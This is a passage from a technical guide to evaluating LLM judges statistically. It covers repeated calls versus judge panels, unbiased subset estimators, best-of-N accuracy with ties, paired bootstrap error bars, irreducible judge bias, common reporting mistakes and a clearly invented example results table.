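| Three judges, one reply each | $0.024 | 0.67 |
| Four judges, one reply each | $0.032 | 0.56 |
| Eight judges, one reply each | $0.064 | 0.41 |

At about $0.03, repeated judging and a panel of different judges perform almost equally, and a panel whose judges shared more of their bias would do worse than repeated judging. If the provider charges for the prompt on every request, eight repeats cost $0.064, the same as the eight-judge panel, and the panel is clearly better.

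## Testing the difference and reporting it

At equal cost, two evaluators often differ by only two or three percentage points, a gap that a different sample of questions could erase or reverse. Testing such a difference takes less data than it may seem, because one recorded set of judgments can be used to measure the judge's performance at several values of K.

### One pool of judgments for every K

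An evaluator who wants results for K = 1, 2, 4 and 8 can make eight calls per answer, keep every score, and estimate the results for the smaller K from subsets of the eight. If all the calls used the same prompt and settings, any two are a fair sample of K = 2. Averaging the results over all 28 pairs gives a steadier estimate than using only the first two calls.

In the ticket question, for example, the judge scored answers A and B in separate calls, so any subset of A's eight scores can be paired with any subset of B's. Ties get half credit in the last column.

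| Calls per answer | Combinations | A ahead | Tie | B ahead | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 67.2% | 21.9% | 10.9% | 78.1% |
| 2 | 784 | 82.9% | 11.7% | 5.4% | 88.8% |
| 4 | 4,900 | 97.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 8 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The last row uses only one combination, so it is much less certain than it looks. Using a pool larger than the largest K of interest avoids this problem.

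Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, prove that the average over all subsets is an unbiased estimate (right on average) of the result from K fresh calls, for any fixed rule that ignores the order of the calls. They also give a fast, exact way to compute majority votes, but *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) points out that a random selection of subsets is unbiased too. If the judge sees each answer order half of the time, every subset should keep that split.

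The pool can't show what happens beyond its size. For a related measure, the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimate exists once the number of attempts exceeds the pool. Extending the curve by eye is also risky, because more calls don't always improve accuracy. In *Holdout Best-of-N*, Shah and Li (2026) give an example with two answers whose true scores are 0 and 0.5, where each call returns the true score plus or minus 1. One call per answer picks the better answer 75% of the time, but averaging two calls per answer picks it only 69% of the time.

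The records should contain each verdict, not just whether it was right, because the result of a vote depends on whether the wrong verdicts agree. Gui and colleagues describe a pool of 20 responses in which eight give the right answer. If nine are drawn at random, the most common answer among them is right 20.5% of the time when the 12 wrong responses all agree and 97.8% of the time when they all differ. The same applies to a judge that can choose A, B or a tie, since its wrong verdicts can also differ.

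### The exact formula for best-of-N

Subsets can also show the effect of the number of candidates. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, generated 128 solutions per problem and wanted to know how often a verifier would pick a right one out of 64. Earlier researchers had drawn random groups of solutions many times and averaged the results. Hosseini and colleagues replaced the random draws with an exact formula. With M answers in the pool, sorted from the highest score to the lowest,

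best-of-N accuracy = Σ C(M − i, N − 1) × cᵢ / C(M, N)

where cᵢ is 1 if the answer at rank i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The answer at rank i wins when it is in the group and the other N − 1 members all rank below it, which can happen in C(M − i, N − 1) ways.

The formula assumes that no two answers have the same score, but in the paper's own example the answers at ranks 5 and 6 both score 0.2. The example has ten answers and groups of four, so the weights of the first seven ranks are 84, 56, 35, 20, 10, 4 and 1, out of 210. The answers at ranks 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8 are right, which gives (84 + 35 + 20 + 4)/210, or 68.1%. Swapping the two tied answers would put the right one at rank 5 and give 71.0%.

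*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) fixes the formula by giving every tied answer the average correctness of its tied group, which is equivalent to breaking ties at random. Each of the two answers then counts as half right, and the result is 69.5% regardless of their order. The correction matters most for single whole-number scores.

Evaluators without labels sometimes measure the quality of the chosen answer by the judge's own score. They should not reuse the scores that picked the winner, because an answer often wins partly because noise raised its score. Even if all the answers are equally good, the highest observed score rises with the number of candidates. To avoid this, Shah and Li hold some scores back. With three calls per answer, the evaluator picks the winner using two, records the winner's score on the third, and repeats this with each call held back in turn. The average of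 the recorded scores is an unbiased estimate of the expected judge score when two calls pick the winner, but it still includes the judge's own bias.

### Paired differences between evaluators

Both evaluators should judge the same answers to the same questions. Some questions are hard for every evaluator, and comparing results question by question cancels much of that shared difficulty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two sets of scores.

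A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data:

1. For each question, compute each evaluator's credit at its chosen K, averaged over subsets if the pool is larger, and subtract one from the other.
2. Draw as many questions as the test contains, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Average their differences.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages is the confidence interval.

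Pooled AUC and calibration error are not simple averages over questions, so the evaluator has to recompute them for both evaluators in every resample.

The unit of analysis must be the whole question, as in the pilot described earlier. Treating repeated judgments of the same question as independent makes the standard error too small, as noted in the documentation of *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations. If several questions concern the same document, the unit should be the document.

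For right-or-wrong results, a formula gives nearly the same answer as the bootstrap. Let b be the share of questions that only the first evaluator gets right, and c the share that only the second gets right. The difference in accuracy is b − c, and over n questions

standard error = √[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n]

Suppose the evaluators disagree in correctness on 10% of questions, with b = 6% and c = 4%. The true difference is 2 points.

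| Questions | Standard error | Difference in standard errors | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.82 points | 1.1 | 19% |
| 1,700 | 0.77 points | 2.6 | 74% |
| 1,950 | 0.71 points | 2.8 | 80% |

The last column uses the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. With 300 questions, an observed difference must be at least about 3.6 points to pass it, so a significant advantage found here in such a small study will greatly overstate the true advantage.

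Ignoring the pairing makes a real difference much harder to detect. If the two accuracies are 82% and 80%, the same difference is 1.5 standard errors in an unpaired test on 1,700 questions, and the test would need about 6,000 questions to have an 80% chance of a significant result. The quick power formula in evalci assumes the results are unpaired, but its simulation option lets the user specify how strongly the two sets of results are linked.

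Averaging over repeated runs can narrow the interval further. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated the smallest significant difference between two typical models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems:

| Analysis | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 8 points |
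| Paired, averaged over runs | 2 to 4 points |

These models were writing programs rather than judging, so the gain may differ for a judge. Averaging helps when run-to-run noise makes up much of the paired difference, so it helps less with a judge that gives nearly the same output on every run.

### What resampling questions leaves out

Resampling questions captures ordinary run noise, because the noise in each question's score is independent, but it misses anything that shifts all the results together. Lail and Markham note that their intervals don't account for changes between runs, which can occur when a cloud provider silently switches users to a different deployment. They collected their data only once, so they couldn't measure the size of such changes.

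If an evaluator collects the single-call scores in March and the eight-call scores in April, an update to the judge in between could look like an effect of repetition. Drawing the scores for every value of K from one pool of calls prevents this. When comparing two models, the evaluator should alternate their calls and judge a fixed set of items again at the end. This will reveal many changes made during collection, but not later ones.

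The software between the evaluator and the model can also corrupt the data. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a gateway stored replies and returned them when it received the same request again. At first, 99.8% of the repeated judgments were exact copies, so run noise appeared to be zero. The reply identifiers revealed the problem, so anyone who repeats a prompt should log them, along with the time and the model version.

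The spread between reruns, by contrast, measures run noise but leaves out the variation that comes from the choice of questions. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. Even if each model repeats its answers exactly on every rerun, its score has a standard error of about 5 points as a measure of general ability, so the 2-point gap isn't reliable evidence that the second model is better.

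### Error that more questions cannot remove

A larger test reduces the uncertainty about questions, but a judge may favor one system on all of them. *Ask Which, Not How Good* measures this effect with nine judges and up to 59 systems, where a system is a model with a particular prompt. For one judge and n questions, the error variance of a system's average score has the form

question-related variance / n + variance of the judge's leaning towards particular systems

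The second term does not contain n, so adding questions does not shrink it. On MT-Bench questions, scored from 0 to 5, the smallest detectable difference between two systems was 0.63 points with 30 questions and 0.54 with 80. Calculated from the published variances, it would still be about 0.47 with unlimited questions.

An ordinary bootstrap over questions leaves out the second term, which made the margin of error 1.3 to 2.8 times too small across four sets of questions. The resulting interval is right for claiming that one system scores higher with this particular judge, but too narrow for claiming that the system is better. All 17 MT-Bench improvements that the study recovered from published papers were smaller than 0.54 points, so judges of this kind could not reliably have confirmed any of them.

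The study expresses the limit as a ceiling on reliability, which is the share of the variance in average scores that would reflect real differences between systems with an unlimited number of questions. On MT-Bench, the ceiling was 0.60 with all nine judges, but these included an old model and a deliberately weak one, which made the problem look worse. With the six current judges, it was 0.80. Asking four judges for pairwise preferences, with each pair shown in both orders, raised the ceiling to 0.986 on a smaller set of systems.

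The ceiling measures only whether judges agree with each other, so it doesn't show that pairwise judging is more accurate. Judges in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* also compared answers in pairs, and some consistently ranked pairs of systems in the opposite order from the human votes. Pairwise judging also brings back position bias. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a system's win rate was 8.6 points higher when the judge saw its answer first, which is more than the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 published win-rate comparisons.

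When evaluators are compared on labeled answers, the standard of correctness doesn't depend on the judge, so a judge's bias only lowers its accuracy. The result may still not hold for other judges. Testing one model on more questions gives a better estimate of how much repetition helps that model, but only testing other models can show whether it helps them too.

### Common reporting errors

Readers often can't check a published comparison. *Ask Which, Not How Good* includes an audit of papers that compare systems with LLM judges. About 46% of those papers reported any uncertainty, 39% gave an exact judge version, and 20% stated whether the evaluation was repeated. The errors below are easier to catch when a paper gives these details.

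**Choosing K, the temperature or a threshold on the test set** makes the chosen setting look better than it is. If ten settings are equally accurate and each measurement has an independent error of 1 point, the best of the ten will look about 1.5 points too good. The usual sign is a result at an unusual setting, such as K = 7, with no mention of separate tuning data. A study can avoid the problem by choosing settings on other questions, or by choosing on one half of the test, scoring the other half, and then swapping the halves. Lail and Markham avoided it for their scoring criteria by saving them in their code repository before collecting any data. Their held-out test of a score blend had about 343 questions and a margin of 4.2 points, too wide to show whether the blend was better or worse than eight plain calls. A study that tests many pairs of evaluators should also correct for the number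 of tests, including those it leaves out of the final table.

Two judges may both be reported with "nine runs" even though one score is the average accuracy of nine separate verdicts and the other is the accuracy of a majority vote over nine verdicts. Averaging gives a precise estimate of accuracy with one call per verdict (K = 1), while voting measures accuracy with nine (K = 9). In the earlier 40/40/20 example, the same judge would score 64.0% by the first method and 69.7% by the second. A table should list the number of calls behind each verdict separately from the number of times the evaluator repeated the whole test.

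**Making several changes at once.** A headline gain may combine a new model, a new prompt and more calls. The repair is to report each change alone as well as the combination, as Lail and Markham's results for GPT-5.4 allow:

| GPT-5.4, top-1 accuracy | 1 call | 8 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Prompt with added criteria | 74.7% | 83.6% |

Under the strict tie rule, the criteria add 3.0 points with one call and 2.1 points with eight, so the gains from the criteria and from repeated calls overlap slightly.

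Dropping failed items can distort a comparison when one judge fails more often than another. Different question counts for different evaluators are the warning sign. Suppose two judges would each be right on 800 of 1,000 questions, but one returns unreadable replies on 50, of which it would have got 20 right. Leaving those out raises its accuracy from 80% to 780/950, or 82.1%. Refusals can't explain counts that are too high, such as the 1,761 and 1,763 questions that Lail and Markham list for Claude Haiku in a test of 1,753. Evaluators should report accuracy on the questions that every method completed, and again on all questions, with failures handled as they would be in use. A failed call also uses up part of the budget, so it should count towards K even though it casts no vote.

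**Reporting agreement with the judge's own majority as accuracy.** This error is likely whenever a study reports accuracy but has no labels. Yagubyan makes it with the 50-vote majority described earlier. A study without labels should call the figure self-agreement, because agreement can rise while accuracy falls. In the earlier example, where half of the items have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.4, going from one vote to nine raises agreement with the long-run majority from 75% to 86.6% but lowers accuracy from 65% to 63.3%.

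As the GPT-5.4 example showed, the relative cost of eight replies depends heavily on the unit, so an author who has already seen the results can pick the unit that favors their preferred method. The evaluator should name the main unit before collecting data and publish the number of calls, the tokens read and written, the price and the waiting time, so that readers can convert the result to other units.

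### A model results table

This example is invented. A team wants to pick the best of four answers and can spend up to $0.12 per question on judging. It has a small judge, S, and a larger one, L, and both return token probabilities. The test has 1,700 questions with one right answer each. The team set the budget, the unit of cost and K = 8 in advance, and used 300 other labeled questions to choose the prompts and to convert both judges' scores into probabilities. It alternated the calls to S and L over two days and broke ties at random. After one retry, 0.3% of S's calls and 0.2% of L's still had unreadable replies. The team counted a question as wrong if any answer lacked a usable score.

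| Evaluator (invented data) | Cost per question | Top-1 accuracy | Difference from eight calls to S (95% interval) | Tie rate | AUC within questions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, one sampled score | $0.032 | 74.0% | −4.4 (−5.7 to −3.1) | 19% | 0.88 | 0.118 |
| S, one expected score | $0.032 | 76.5% | −1.9 (−3.0 to −0.8) | 0% | 0.90 | 0.108 |
| S, mean of eight expected scores | $0.116 | 78.4% | – | 0% | 0.91 | 0.101 |
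| L, one expected score | $0.112 | 80.4% | +2.0 (0.5 to 3.5) | 0% | 0.92 | 0.099 |

L was right and eight calls to S were wrong on 102 questions, and the reverse was true on 68. Together, these questions make up the 10% disagreement used in the power example. The 95% interval for the difference between the two methods' Brier scores is −0.006 to 0.002.

We can conclude from these numbers that, on questions like these and at these prices, one call to L picks the right answer more often than eight calls to S for about the same money. Repetition also improves S by 1.9 points, for 3.6 times the cost. Comparing the eight calls only with one sampled score would have put that gain at 4.4 points, but more than half of the 4.4 comes from reading the score probabilities, which takes only a single call.

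The table does not show that L gives better probabilities, since the interval for the difference in Brier score includes zero. It also does not show that L is the best use of $0.12, because the team did not test a reward model, a panel of judges or a larger pool of candidates. If the price of L rose by 10%, one call per answer would no longer fit the budget.
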